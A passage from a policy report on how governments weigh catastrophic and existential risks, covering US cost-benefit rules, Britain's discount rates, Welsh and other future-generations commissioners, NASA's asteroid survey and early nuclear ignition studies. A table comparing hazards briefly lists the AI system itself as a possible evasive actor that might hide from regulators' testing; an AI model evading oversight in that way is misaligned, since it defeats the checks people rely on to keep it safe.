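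A footnote in the April draft also encouraged analysts to consider whether a regulation involving a catastrophic risk might impose costs on future generations. Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023), in *LawAI’s thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, welcomed the footnote but saw a gap. The draft told agencies to look far enough ahead to include all the important effects "likely to result" from a rule. An agency could read "likely" as excluding a disaster with a one-in-a-thousand chance, so they asked OMB to define the word to include very improbable catastrophes. They also wanted a minimum period of analysis and a zero discount rate for irreversible harm, because nobody can invest a resource that no longer exists. They acknowledged the known objection that a zero rate can make postponing protection look sensible.

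The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explained its final decisions in *OMB Circular No. A-4* (2023), a response to public comments. Some commenters had asked it to limit predictions of effects centuries ahead, but OMB refused to set artificial limits where the evidence allowed an estimate. It also let agencies count effects on foreigners living abroad in their main analysis in some circumstances, such as when doing so might induce other countries to regulate the same global harm. This option would have suited rules on pandemics.

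The revision lasted about fifteen months. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) says its changes generally made regulation look more worthwhile and that opponents of strict regulation disliked them. At the end of January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version. The Environmental Data & Governance Initiative's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports an objection that this conflicted with the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act, but the 2003 version is in force again. It allows agencies to add a calculation at a lower discount rate when a rule affects later generations, and tells them to report effects abroad separately. OMB issued new discount rates in March 2026, but its *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94* (2026) states that they do not apply to regulatory analysis.

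Viscusi, in *Viscusi Circular A-4 peer review comments and guidance for future revisions*, credits the long life of the circular's 2003 version to a neutral framework that administrations of both parties could use. That framework now carries less weight. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, write that the administration has told agencies to repeal or trim rules based on whether a statute requires them, regardless of their costs and benefits. Under that policy, a discretionary rule to prevent a catastrophe would be at risk of repeal however large its benefits, while a rule required by Congress would be safer.

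A recent change at the Environmental Protection Agency shows how cost-benefit analysis can leave out uncertain benefits. In a January 2026 rule on gas turbines, the agency said it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of cleaner air while it looked for better techniques, because the old figures had conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted. It still put a dollar figure on the costs of compliance. However, Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) points out that Congress told the agency to set air standards without weighing industry's costs against monetised health benefits, so the change did not remove its duty to regulate. An agency that can drop a benefit this well studied can easily drop the benefit of preventing an engineered plague, and no comparable statute would make it act anyway.

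### Britain's Green Book

The British Treasury's Green Book, which departments use to appraise policies and spending, has long had a declining discount rate. In the 2022 edition, the rate is 3.5 per cent for the first 30 years and falls in steps to 1 per cent after 300 years. At those rates, a loss of $1 trillion in a century is worth about $51 billion today, nearly the same as at a flat 3 per cent. The rate for effects on life and health starts at 1.5 per cent. The Treasury announced in 2025 that it would revise the book and have experts review the discount rate.

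The British discount rate of 3.5 per cent already includes 1 percentage point for catastrophic risk, along with 2 points for expected growth and half a point for impatience. Winter and colleagues quote the 2003 edition, which defines such a catastrophe as an event "so devastating that all returns from policies, programmes or projects are eliminated".

A risk of 1 per cent a year amounts to 63 per cent over a century, far above most specialists' estimates of the risk of extinction. The Stern Review of climate economics used 0.1 per cent a year, or about 10 per cent over a century. The Treasury's 1 per cent also covers new technology or political upheaval that could make a project worthless without killing anyone.

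Winter and colleagues admire the British approach for taking catastrophe into account. The declining schedule does help future generations, but the catastrophe term raises the discount rate, so a department that believed the end of civilisation was more likely would give less weight to the future. This is reasonable for a bridge, which would have no value if civilisation ended, but it makes little sense for a policy meant to prevent the catastrophe, because the term treats the risk as fixed. The 2022 edition also lists technological disruption and natural disasters among the unpredictable risks that appraisals do not normally include. The Treasury thus assumes a large catastrophic risk when it sets the rate, but does not ordinarily ask departments to value reducing it.

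### Can governments use probabilities that nobody can verify?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers estimate risk by counting similar past events, but no past event is similar to extinction from AI. Astronomers calculate the risk from asteroids using a well-tested theory, but no such theory exists for AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement. Some have a good record of predicting elections or wars, but that is little evidence of skill with very rare events. Someone who puts the yearly chance of extinction at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at one in a million will both look right in almost every year.

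Estimates of existential risk differ widely even among people who have discussed the question at length. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median generalist with a good forecasting record put it at 0.38 per cent. RAND had similar doubts about such estimates when it chose not to centre its assessment on probabilities.

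Phillips-Robins rejects the idea that some risks are too uncertain to be given a probability. People who say nobody can put a probability on a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow still take the train, which they would not do if they thought an attack at all likely. A regulator who leaves a laboratory alone is also making a decision that makes sense only if the danger is below some level. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a government can avoid estimating the risk, but it does not show that the estimate is accurate, which was Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint.

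Break-even analysis calculates how high a regulation's benefits would have to be to justify it (Sunstein 2024), which partly avoids the difficulty of estimating a catastrophe's probability. Suppose a laboratory rule costs $118 million a year and is meant to prevent a plague that would kill a million Americans. At $11.8 million a life, the plague would cost $11.8 trillion, so the rule breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of the plague by one in 100,000. Officials can then debate whether it does. OMB's April 2023 draft recommended the technique for catastrophes whose probabilities are hard to estimate. Farber, in *Breaking Bad?*, doubts that it makes decisions more rational in hard cases. It does little to help an official who has no idea whether the rule would lower the chance by one in 100,000 or one in ten million.

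Cost-benefit analysis works better for cheap measures. On Shulman and Thornley's harsh assumptions, their $10 billion for AI safety would pay for itself if it cut the decade's risk of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. That is roughly 3 per cent of the AI risk estimated by the tournament's generalists, and less than half of 1 per cent of the risk estimated by the specialists. The eightfold disagreement hardly matters here, though somebody still has to judge whether the research would reduce the risk that much. The same disagreement could easily decide whether a ban on AI development costing trillions of dollars passed a cost-benefit test. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore has most force against costly restrictions. They favour policies that would be useful across a wide range of views about the risk.

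### Fat tails

Another objection is that even with usable probabilities, the cost-benefit calculation might have no sensible answer. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman proved a result about climate change that he called the dismal theorem. It concerns fat-tailed risks, where the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the damage grows.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that there is a one-in-ten chance of losing $1 trillion, a one-in-twenty chance of losing $2 trillion, a one-in-forty chance of losing $4 trillion, and so on for ever. Each possibility adds $100 billion to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. In Weitzman's version, scientists have too little data to rule out an extreme response of the climate, and each further fall in people's consumption hurts more than the last, without limit as consumption approaches zero. The analysis then implies that society should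 give up almost everything it has for a slightly smaller chance of disaster, which Weitzman did not recommend. He concluded that the result may depend mostly on what the analyst assumes about the extremes, where there is the least evidence.

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions, where the tail is fat enough and the harm grows without limit. With a ceiling on the harm, the expected loss is finite. If the worst possible loss in the example is the brief's $2,000 trillion or so, the series stops after twelve steps and the expected loss is $1.2 trillion. Nordhaus also noted that societies do not act as if they would pay any amount to avoid a tiny chance of ruin, and that governments can learn as the planet warms and change course.

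Nordhaus was right that the infinite result is not a general truth. In the example, doubling the ceiling adds only $100 billion. But with a fatter tail, the result would depend heavily on the ceiling, and there is no settled method for choosing one. Learning as the threat develops also helps much less with an engineered plague than with slow warming. Phillips-Robins proposes a practical compromise in which agencies calculate what they can and add a rigorous argument in words whenever the result depends on a very small probability of a very large loss.

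### Could a tiny probability justify anything?

The Future of Humanity Institute quoted the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion people might yet live if humanity lasted as long as a successful species. If their lives count as much as present ones, a programme that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save 500,000 lives on average. Valued at $7 million each, with no discounting, those lives would be worth $3.5 trillion. Almost anyone with a frightening scenario could claim that their programme would reduce the risk by one in a billion, and no official could disprove it.

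Shulman and Thornley think that basing policy on the value of all future lives would lead governments to heavily tax people today, cut pensions and medical care, and restrict even slightly dangerous technologies, and that voters would remove any government that tried. They regard this as a decisive reason for democracies not to do it. Standard cost-benefit analysis limits spending because it counts only what living people would pay for their own safety. By that measure, a one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk of human extinction would save a third of one American life on average and justify spending about $2.3 million.

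Under this limit, a catastrophe that killed every American would count the same whether or not the rest of humanity survived, and bunkers that might let a few thousand people rebuild civilisation would hardly ever pass a cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley suggest also counting what citizens would pay for moral reasons. The US Justice Department once did this when it justified a rule on access for disabled people partly by what people who did not use wheelchairs would pay to help those who did. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term prospects, that would support $1.65 billion of annual spending, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough to build extensive refuges. Nobody has established that Americans would pay this much, and Coleman and colleagues' American respondents ranked preventing extinction below law and order.

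## Commissioners and committees for future generations

A few legislatures have passed laws that appoint someone to speak for future generations, who have no vote, rather than ordering a study of one danger. Wales has the best-known example, a commissioner who has advised and reviewed public bodies since 2016. Israel abolished a similar office and Hungary downgraded one, while Finland gave the task to a parliamentary committee that has lasted more than thirty years. A general duty to think about the long term could in principle cover nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, but in Wales it has hardly done so.

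### What the Welsh Act requires

The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* places duties on public bodies and creates the post of Future Generations Commissioner. It binds 56 bodies, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Report 2025* (2025), including the Welsh ministers, the 22 local councils and the health boards. Their central duty is to carry out sustainable development, which means meeting the needs of the present without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own. Each body has to do the following:

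1. It sets and publishes objectives that will contribute as much as possible to seven national goals. These are a prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible Wales, with cohesive communities, and with a vibrant culture and thriving Welsh language.
2. It takes all reasonable steps to meet those objectives.
3. Throughout, it takes account of five "ways of working": thinking long-term, preventing problems, fitting its objectives together with those of other bodies, collaborating, and involving the public.

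Welsh ministers must also publish a report on future trends within a year of each Welsh general election. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring them to assess existential risks.

The commissioner's general duty is to act as a guardian of future generations' ability to meet their needs. Most of the commissioner's powers are mild, such as giving advice, doing research and encouraging good practice. The strongest is the power to review a public body, which must hand over relevant information unless another law forbids it. If the commissioner then makes recommendations, the body must take all reasonable steps to follow them, unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another course. It must publish its response either way, and give reasons for rejecting any recommendation. The American law on catastrophic risk has no such duty to respond.

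However, commissioners have used their power to conduct reviews only twice in ten years. The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026), an inquiry by the Welsh parliament, found that the main obstacle was money. Reviews are expensive, ministers fund the office, and a change in accounting rules stopped the commissioner from saving reserves to pay for them. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, told the inquiry that the threat of a review had sometimes got a public body to act. But the Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, said it was unclear whether the two reviews had changed anything.

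The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can* (2026), a briefing for the new Welsh government, reports that 50 of the 56 bodies responded to the 50 recommendations in the 2025 report. Of those recommendations, 22 per cent had been adopted and 30 per cent accepted. The Act's effect is harder to judge, because a council might have done the same things without it. The Auditor General for Wales concluded in 2025 that the Act was influencing plans and daily decisions but not driving the system-wide change its makers intended.

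### How the courts have treated the duty

Parents made the first attempt to enforce the Act in court when they tried to stop Neath Port Talbot council from closing Cymer Afan Comprehensive. They argued that the council had neglected the effect on the community. In March 2019 the High Court refused to let the case go ahead. BBC News' *Law to protect future generations in Wales 'useless'* reported that Mrs Justice Lambert described the duty as "deliberately vague, general and aspirational" and said that judicial review was not the way to enforce it. She added that the closure was consistent with the council's own published objectives anyway. The parents' barrister called the Act "virtually useless" if individuals could not rely on it.

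No one has yet used the Act to successfully challenge a public body's decision. Caer Smyth, a legal scholar at Cardiff University, told the Senedd inquiry that some parts of it may still be enforceable, such as the duty to take account of the five ways of working. But that duty is procedural, so a court could ask whether a health board had considered the long term but would normally let the board decide how much weight to give it. A board that briefly considered an engineered pandemic and then did nothing would probably survive a legal challenge.

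The Welsh government told the inquiry that it had chosen not to give people enforceable rights because the Act was meant to change how officials think. Several public bodies agreed, fearing that stricter enforcement would replace cooperation with box-ticking. As a compromise, the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee recommended that the next government consider letting the commissioner bring legal challenges, and that the Senedd eventually appoint and fund the commissioner in place of ministers. It also wanted a rapid review of the Act, with draft findings by June 2027. Plaid Cymru also promised a review in its manifesto.

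### How far the Welsh duty reaches

The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Report 2025 Executive Summary* (2025) lists all 37 findings of the commissioner's main statutory report. The only finding on AI is that the Welsh public sector is not adequately prepared to harness AI's benefits and manage its risks. No finding concerns nuclear war or pandemics, whether engineered or natural. Six deal with climate and nature, but they cover matters such as emissions targets, land use and investment, not the small chance of extreme warming. The 2026 briefing lists AI and food as areas of focus within the commissioner's work on the economy.

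This is partly because Wales is not a sovereign state. The British government controls defence, so a Welsh commissioner could do little about nuclear weapons except object. This explanation is weaker for pandemics, since Welsh ministers run the health service and the Act requires them to prevent problems.

The design of the duty probably matters more. The Act lets each body choose its own objectives, and a body will tend to choose from the problems it already has. A health board with long waiting lists can satisfy the Act by trying to prevent diabetes, a serious long-term problem that its staff understand. The board could also consider an engineered virus, but nothing in the Act's wording prompts it to. The commissioner has to help all 56 bodies with their objectives, and so is drawn towards the same subjects. Ministers could correct this without changing the law by covering extreme risks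 in their next report on future trends, which is due by May 2027.

### Two offices that lost their power and a committee that lasted

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a commissioner for future generations in 2001. The commissioner had considerable powers, including the ability to delay legislation. Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor MacKillop, two academics who gave evidence to the Senedd inquiry, said that these powers led to the post's abolition after a single term.

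In 2008, Hungary's parliament elected an ombudsman for future generations, who dealt mainly with environmental complaints. The constitution that took effect in 2012 merged the country's separate ombudsmen into one office, and the ombudsman for future generations became a deputy within it.

Finland's parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. The government submits a report on the future once each parliamentary term, and the committee, made up of ordinary members of parliament, prepares parliament's reply. The committee has also published studies of new technologies, including AI, though mostly as sources of economic and social change. It rarely handles bills and cannot delay them.

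These cases suggest that offices that can obstruct a government are likely to lose their powers, while those that only give advice may survive for decades. The Welsh commissioner, who has survived with weak powers, fits this pattern. But four cases are too few to prove it, and there are other explanations. Hungary reorganised all its ombudsmen at once, so it may not have been reacting to the one for future generations. Finland's committee may have lasted because its members are legislators, who would have to vote to abolish their own committee.

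### Boyd and Wilson's commissioner for extreme risks

A legislature could limit a guardian's job to catastrophes, as Boyd and Wilson (2021) proposed for New Zealand in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*. They looked at other countries' arrangements, including futures commissioners and parliamentary committees, and judged that none had the capacity to do the work they proposed. New Zealand's own planning was no better. Its pandemic plans had concentrated on influenza, and decision-makers had not considered closing the border or running managed quarantine, which turned out to be the most effective measures against covid. The country also kept secret its national risk register, which reportedly covered 42 risks.

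Boyd and Wilson argued that a body dealing with extreme risks needs seven qualities. It should look ahead, bring together information on all the risks, and coordinate departments that would otherwise work separately. The other four qualities concern how it behaves.

- *Apolitical*: its work should not depend on the election cycle or on what a minister would like to hear.
- *Transparent*: outsiders should be able to check its estimates. Publishing a risk also puts pressure on the government either to address it or to say openly that it accepts it.
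- *Adaptive*: it should revise its methods as technology changes, and help other institutions to do the same.
- *Accountable*: a named person should be responsible for overseeing risks that cut across departments.

They then compared eight possible structures.

| Structure | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Risk team in the prime minister's department | Already exists, close to the top decision-makers | Secretive and open to political use |
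| Parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks | Independent, with a mandate in law | Government could ignore the advice |
| Parliamentary select committee | Can hold inquiries and is likely to last | Inherently political |
| Independent commission | Independent, with clear responsibility for advising | Outside the core of government |
| Team under the chief science adviser | Specialised skills | Work can stop when the adviser changes |
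| Ministry for the future | Many experts in one place | A minister controls it |
| Auditor-General | Already exists and is apolitical | Risk would be one task among many |
| Futures advisers in every agency | Expertise throughout government | Familiar issues could crowd out new ones |

The drawback in the last row resembles what happened in Wales, where a duty spread across 56 bodies led them to think further ahead about familiar problems. Boyd and Wilson preferred the parliamentary commissioner, perhaps working with a select committee. The commissioner would rank catastrophes by the yearly loss that action could avoid, have independent experts look for weaknesses in government plans, and oversee public reports covering at least the next 50 years. The law would guarantee the office's funding.

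The comparison slightly favours the commissioner because the post does not exist. Boyd and Wilson say it could have all seven qualities "by design", but they judge the prime minister's risk team by its actual record. They acknowledge that governments sometimes ignore the existing commissioner for the environment, the model for their proposal. A duty on ministers to publish a reply, as Welsh public bodies must after a review, would partly solve this problem with little added burden.

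A small country might also be reluctant to pay for any of this because it could free-ride on other countries' efforts. Boyd and Wilson answer that New Zealand should concentrate on dangers that might start there and on disasters that its people have an unusually good chance of surviving, such as a nuclear winter or an extreme pandemic. New Zealand would keep much of the benefit of preparing to survive, so the incentive to free-ride is weaker than it is for prevention.

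### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe

A specialist office would have to decide which futures to guard against, and it would probably recruit its experts from the field of existential risk research. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argues that this field is too small and too unrepresentative of humanity to have so much influence. Cremer and Kemp were part of the field themselves, at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

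Cremer and Kemp argue that the most influential work on existential risk combines three uncommon beliefs: transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Transhumanists see value in humans becoming enhanced or digital beings. Total utilitarians think people should maximise total well-being, partly by bringing more happy people into existence. Strong longtermists think effects on the far future should often decide what people do now. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Most people in the field work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its money comes from technology billionaires. Cremer and Kemp accept that none of this makes the beliefs false, but they think it is risky to base decisions for everyone on a view that few people hold.

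These beliefs affect what counts as a disaster. Under Bostrom's definition, as Cremer and Kemp read it, a humanity that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe, much as if nuclear war had wiped it out. They think people agree far more readily that extinction is bad than that such a future is, which is another reason for a statute to refer to extinction rather than "humanity's potential".

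The beliefs may also affect the remedies. Cremer and Kemp noted that a leading book in the field treated AI as the greatest risk but recommended research to make it safe rather than delaying or halting its development. They also feared that governments would use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers, and criticised Bostrom for discussing constant surveillance of everyone as a defence against very dangerous inventions.

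They wanted researchers from more varied backgrounds, and wanted citizens' assemblies to deliberate on proposed policies before governments adopt them. They gave three reasons: everybody bears the risk, diverse groups make better judgements than uniform ones, and ordinary citizens would reject extreme measures. The second reason is the weakest because it rests partly on theory and computer models of problem-solving, which do not show that an assembly could estimate the chance of a modified virus escaping from a laboratory.

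The natural reply to Cremer and Kemp is that assessment needs specialists. Boyd and Wilson, though not responding to them, argue that where a society cannot learn from experience, it needs impartial and quantitative expert assessment to notice the danger at all. This is convincing for questions such as how a virus spreads or how much smoke a burning city produces, but not for whether to accept surveillance in exchange for safety, on which a virologist has no special authority. Rosen had made a similar objection to Posner's science court.

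The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Cremer and Kemp want to separate the scientific study of extinction from the ethics of it, and Boyd and Wilson suggest citizens' juries and public agreement on how much risk is acceptable. Specialists could therefore publish risk estimates and an assembly could consider how to respond, though choosing which dangers to study would still involve values as well as expertise.

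Coleman and colleagues' surveys suggest that public participation might not give extinction a higher priority. Cremer and Kemp point out that citizens often become more concerned when they deliberate at length, and that assemblies on climate change have recommended sweeping measures. But climate change, unlike an engineered plague, already does visible damage. A commissioner could also put the case for later generations to an assembly, but only living people would vote.

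## Asteroids: a numerical target that an agency could meet

This report includes asteroids because they are the clearest case of a legislature ordering an agency to deal with a possible cause of human extinction, although they are a natural hazard and Beckstead and Ord thought the risk from natural hazards must be small. The Welsh Act tells public bodies to think about the long term in general, whereas the United States Congress set NASA two targets, each with a percentage of dangerous objects to find and a deadline. NASA met the first target a few years late and has found only half of the objects that the second required.

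### The two targets

The first target began in 1994, when the House science committee asked NASA to find most near-Earth objects more than a kilometre wide within a decade, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards*. NASA had reported that these objects posed the greatest hazard and that a thorough survey could find most of them in that time. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA’s New NEO Mission Will Substantially Reduce Time to Find Hazardous Asteroids* recounts that Congress set the target at 90 per cent within ten years in 1998, the same year NASA set up a programme office. The National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) reports that NASA was close to the target by 2009, though astronomers found a previously unknown object two to three kilometres wide that year. NASA announced in 2011 that it had passed 90 per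 cent.

The second target is in a statute, the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act of 30 December 2005. Its text, in the US Code's *Near-Earth Objects* (2018), opens with the finding that near-Earth objects are a "serious and credible threat to humankind" and mentions the extinction of the dinosaurs. The Act covers asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them within 1.3 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. It makes a survey of those at least 140 metres wide compulsory, since NASA's Administrator "shall plan, develop, and implement" it, but sets cataloguing 90 per cent of them within 15 years only as a goal.

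The table compares the two, using the counts in NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025).

| | First target | Second target |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Over 1 km | 140 m or more |
| Likely damage from an impact | Worldwide | Regional |
| Deadline for 90 per cent | 2008 | End of 2020 |
| Found by August 2025 | 874 | 11,373 |
| Estimated number still to find | 50 | 14,000 |
| Share found | 95 per cent | 45 per cent |

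The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) put the share for the second target at 24 per cent in September 2014 and 45 per cent in April 2025. At that pace, about two percentage points a year, NASA would reach 90 per cent around 2048. The pace is not rising. The European Space Agency NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) lists 43,227 known near-Earth asteroids of all sizes, but this year's discoveries are a few hundred behind last year's.

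To catch up, NASA is building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will detect the heat of asteroids instead of the sunlight they reflect. It should find objects as dark as coal and will be able to look closer to the Sun than ground telescopes can. GAO's *NASA* (2026), an audit of the agency's large projects published in July, gives a budget of $1,595.1 million and a commitment to launch by June 2028. NASA is aiming for September 2027, according to Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter*, and NASA (2026) reported in October that the telescope's sunshade was ready. However, GAO found small cash reserves, faults in the detector system and delays at a test facility. The project had also discovered that it might need three observations of each object, rather than two, to track its orbit well enough.

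The telescope should complete the survey within 10 to 12 years of operation, between 2037 and 2040. That is roughly 17 to 20 years after the deadline.

### What finding them does to the risk

RAND estimated that an object about three kilometres wide hits the Earth roughly once every ten million years. For someone who does not know where any of the asteroids are, the chance of such an impact is therefore about 1 in 100,000 per century.

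Cataloguing asteroids lowers the estimated chance of an impact. NASA JPL's *Asteroid Watch* explains that astronomers compute an asteroid's orbit by finding the ellipse that best fits every observation of it. With enough observations, they can predict its position decades ahead. An asteroid that they know will miss Earth no longer counts towards the estimate. If they have found a share *f* of the objects and none is on course to hit, the remaining chance per century is (1 − *f*) ÷ 100,000. That is 1 in a million with 90 per cent found, and 1 in 2 million with 95 per cent found.

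The Watchers, a news site on natural hazards, reports that no known asteroid over a kilometre wide is currently a threat. Astronomers have probably found a larger share of three-kilometre objects than of one-kilometre ones, because larger objects are brighter. According to Universe Today, scientists are fairly sure they have found all the near-Earth asteroids a few kilometres wide.

The calculation assumes that the missing asteroids are no more likely to hit Earth than the known ones. They may be missing because their orbits are unusual, like that of the object from 2009, which travels round the Sun in the opposite direction to most others. The calculation also leaves out comets, which RAND's frequency includes. Many comets arrive from the outer solar system with little warning. If, for illustration, comets caused one in twenty large impacts, they would add a chance of 1 in 2 million per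 century, about as much as the missing asteroids. NASA could not reduce that chance by cataloguing more asteroids.

The survey showed that the asteroids it found were not on course to hit Earth. If one had been, somebody would have had to deflect it. The Act imposes a duty to assess the danger, with a numerical target, but requires only an analysis of how deflection might work.

In 2022 NASA tested one deflection method by crashing a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit by about 33 minutes. The European probe Hera arrived in November 2026 and found a stadium-sized crater across one face. But Dimorphos is only 151 metres wide, and a three-kilometre asteroid has about 8,000 times its volume. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that no deflection system was available even for the smaller objects.

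### Why NASA met one target and missed the other

Both targets gave NASA something it could count. Astronomers estimate the total number of asteroids by counting those in one part of the sky, so they can express progress as a percentage, though the percentage changes when the estimate does. Both targets also made one agency responsible, whereas under the law on global catastrophic risk, two officials consult sixteen other bodies. No industry had a reason to object to a telescope. The work also has public support. In a Pew survey that the Inspector General cites, six in ten Americans called monitoring asteroids a top priority for NASA.

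Public reporting probably mattered less at first. The 2005 Act required only two reports, one after a year and one in the fifth year. Congress did not require annual reports on progress and spending until 2017, and by then NASA had no realistic chance of meeting the deadline.

The second target shared all the other advantages and, unlike the 1994 request, had the force of a statute. It was also much harder to meet, because there are about 27 times as many objects to find and a 140-metre asteroid reflects about a fiftieth as much light as an equally reflective one a kilometre wide. Telescopes on the ground could nearly finish the first survey. The National Academies advised in 2019 that NASA would need a dedicated infrared space telescope to finish the second in about ten years (NASA 2020).

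In 2009 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, found that the administration had not requested new funds for the 140-metre goal and that Congress had not appropriated any. It concluded that the existing surveys could not meet the goal. NASA was then spending about $4 million a year on them, according to SpaceNews. By December 2018 NASA did not expect to reach 90 per cent before 2034, even with a space telescope, according to Physics Today's *NASA pushes for asteroid detection satellite*.

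NASA kept delaying funding for the telescope even after choosing it. The project needed $174.2 million in the 2023 financial year and received $90 million. The Inspector General found that such funding constraints raised the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and moved the launch from 2026 to 2028. Planetary defence competes with missions that explore the solar system for the same budget, and the Inspector General cites evidence that many researchers valued it less because it serves a practical purpose. In May 2025 the office in charge of planetary defence had one full-time civil servant, as its predecessor had in 2014.

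The target was still useful after NASA missed it. In 2020 the Inspector General recommended that NASA request enough money to complete the survey, and NASA agreed and then funded the telescope. In 2022 Congress told NASA to give the telescope priority and to report every year until it reaches 90 per cent. GAO lists the 2005 Act as the source of the telescope's requirements. NASA might have built something similar without a target, but its auditors would have had to argue about how much searching was enough instead of just comparing 45 per cent with the required 90.

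NASA also uses a number to decide when to issue a warning. If an object more than 10 metres wide has at least a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, NASA must notify the White House, Congress and other agencies. The asteroid 2024 YR4 passed that threshold in January 2025, and NASA issued the warning. By the end of February, further observations had reduced the estimated chance to almost zero. A fixed threshold should ease the fear of blame that Caviola and colleagues found, because no official has to decide whether to give the warning.

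### What the other dangers lack

Nuclear war, engineered pathogens and AI lack most of these advantages.

| | Asteroids | Nuclear war | Engineered pathogens | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known frequency | Yes, from craters and observations | No | No | No |
| Hostile or evasive actor | None | Rival governments | Attackers, careless laboratories | Malicious users, possibly the system itself |
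| Something to count | The hazards themselves | Warheads | Laboratories, orders for DNA | Companies, large models |
| One agency able to do the job | Yes, for the survey | No, it depends on other states | No, the work is spread across departments and countries | No, for the same reason |
| Organised opposition | None; rivals for funds | Armed forces, arms makers | Some laboratories and firms | Some AI companies |

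The second row matters most because observing an asteroid does not change its course, so a catalogue of asteroids stays accurate. By contrast, a government can hide some of its missiles if it learns how a rival counts them.

Finding 90 per cent of asteroids removes about 90 per cent of the risk only because the missing ones are roughly as dangerous as the rest. Suppose, by contrast, that a country has 1,000 laboratories capable of modifying viruses and its inspectors approve 900 of them. That would not remove nine-tenths of the danger, because anyone making a weapon would try to use one of the other 100. The same would be true if a regulator tested nine-tenths of the most powerful AI models, because the untested tenth might belong to the developers with most to hide.

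The other dangers also lack an agreed starting figure to multiply. Even for nuclear weapons, which governments can count, halving the number of warheads would not necessarily halve the chance of war, though it might make a war less deadly.

Legislatures can still set numerical targets for precautions, such as the share of DNA orders that suppliers check or of laboratories that inspectors visit. Such a target would show whether an agency was doing its work, but not how much risk remained. It would also give auditors something to measure, which is how the asteroid law eventually led to a telescope.

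A numerical target can also lead governments to spend money on whatever is easiest to count. The 140-metre survey may well be worth $1.6 billion as protection against regional disasters, but it does little to reduce the risk of extinction, because astronomers have already found most of the asteroids big enough to cause it. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, offers a way to check for this problem by asking how much better a government could spend its money on protection if research removed its uncertainty. He uses asteroids, extinct comets and nuclear war as examples, and argues that the method works best when applied to all the major catastrophic risks together. Stored food would help survivors of either a nuclear war or a large impact, so a study of asteroids alone would undervalue it. Congress never asked NASA for such a comparison, and the agency would have had no authority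 to act on one.

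## Nuclear war: studies ordered eighty years after the weapon

Physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, made the first official check on whether a technology could end life on Earth, though no law required it. They calculated that a nuclear explosion could not set the atmosphere alight. A nuclear war is more likely to kill most of humanity through famine caused by smoke from burning cities, but scientists did not prominently warn of this until the 1980s. The United States Congress ordered a review of that danger in its defence authorisation act for 2021, and in December 2024 the UN General Assembly created an international panel on the effects of nuclear war.

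### The check at Los Alamos

According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, the physicist Edward Teller's wartime calculations suggested that a fission explosion might be hot enough to start runaway fusion in the air. He took the problem to Hans Bethe, the head of the theoretical division, who helped show that this would not happen. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument as report LA-602 in August 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

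A fusion reaction can spread through air only if it supplies energy faster than radiation removes it. In air heated by a bomb, some colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse and release energy that could heat the air next to them. Meanwhile, the hot electrons radiate energy, most of which escapes because air is transparent to that radiation. Where the three physicists lacked measurements, they assumed the worst, for instance that very fast nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they touch. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature.

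Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still concluded that further work was "highly desirable", because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, showed that neither the air nor the sea could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. Igniting the oceans would require a bomb of 20 million megatons and seawater with twenty times its actual concentration of heavy hydrogen.

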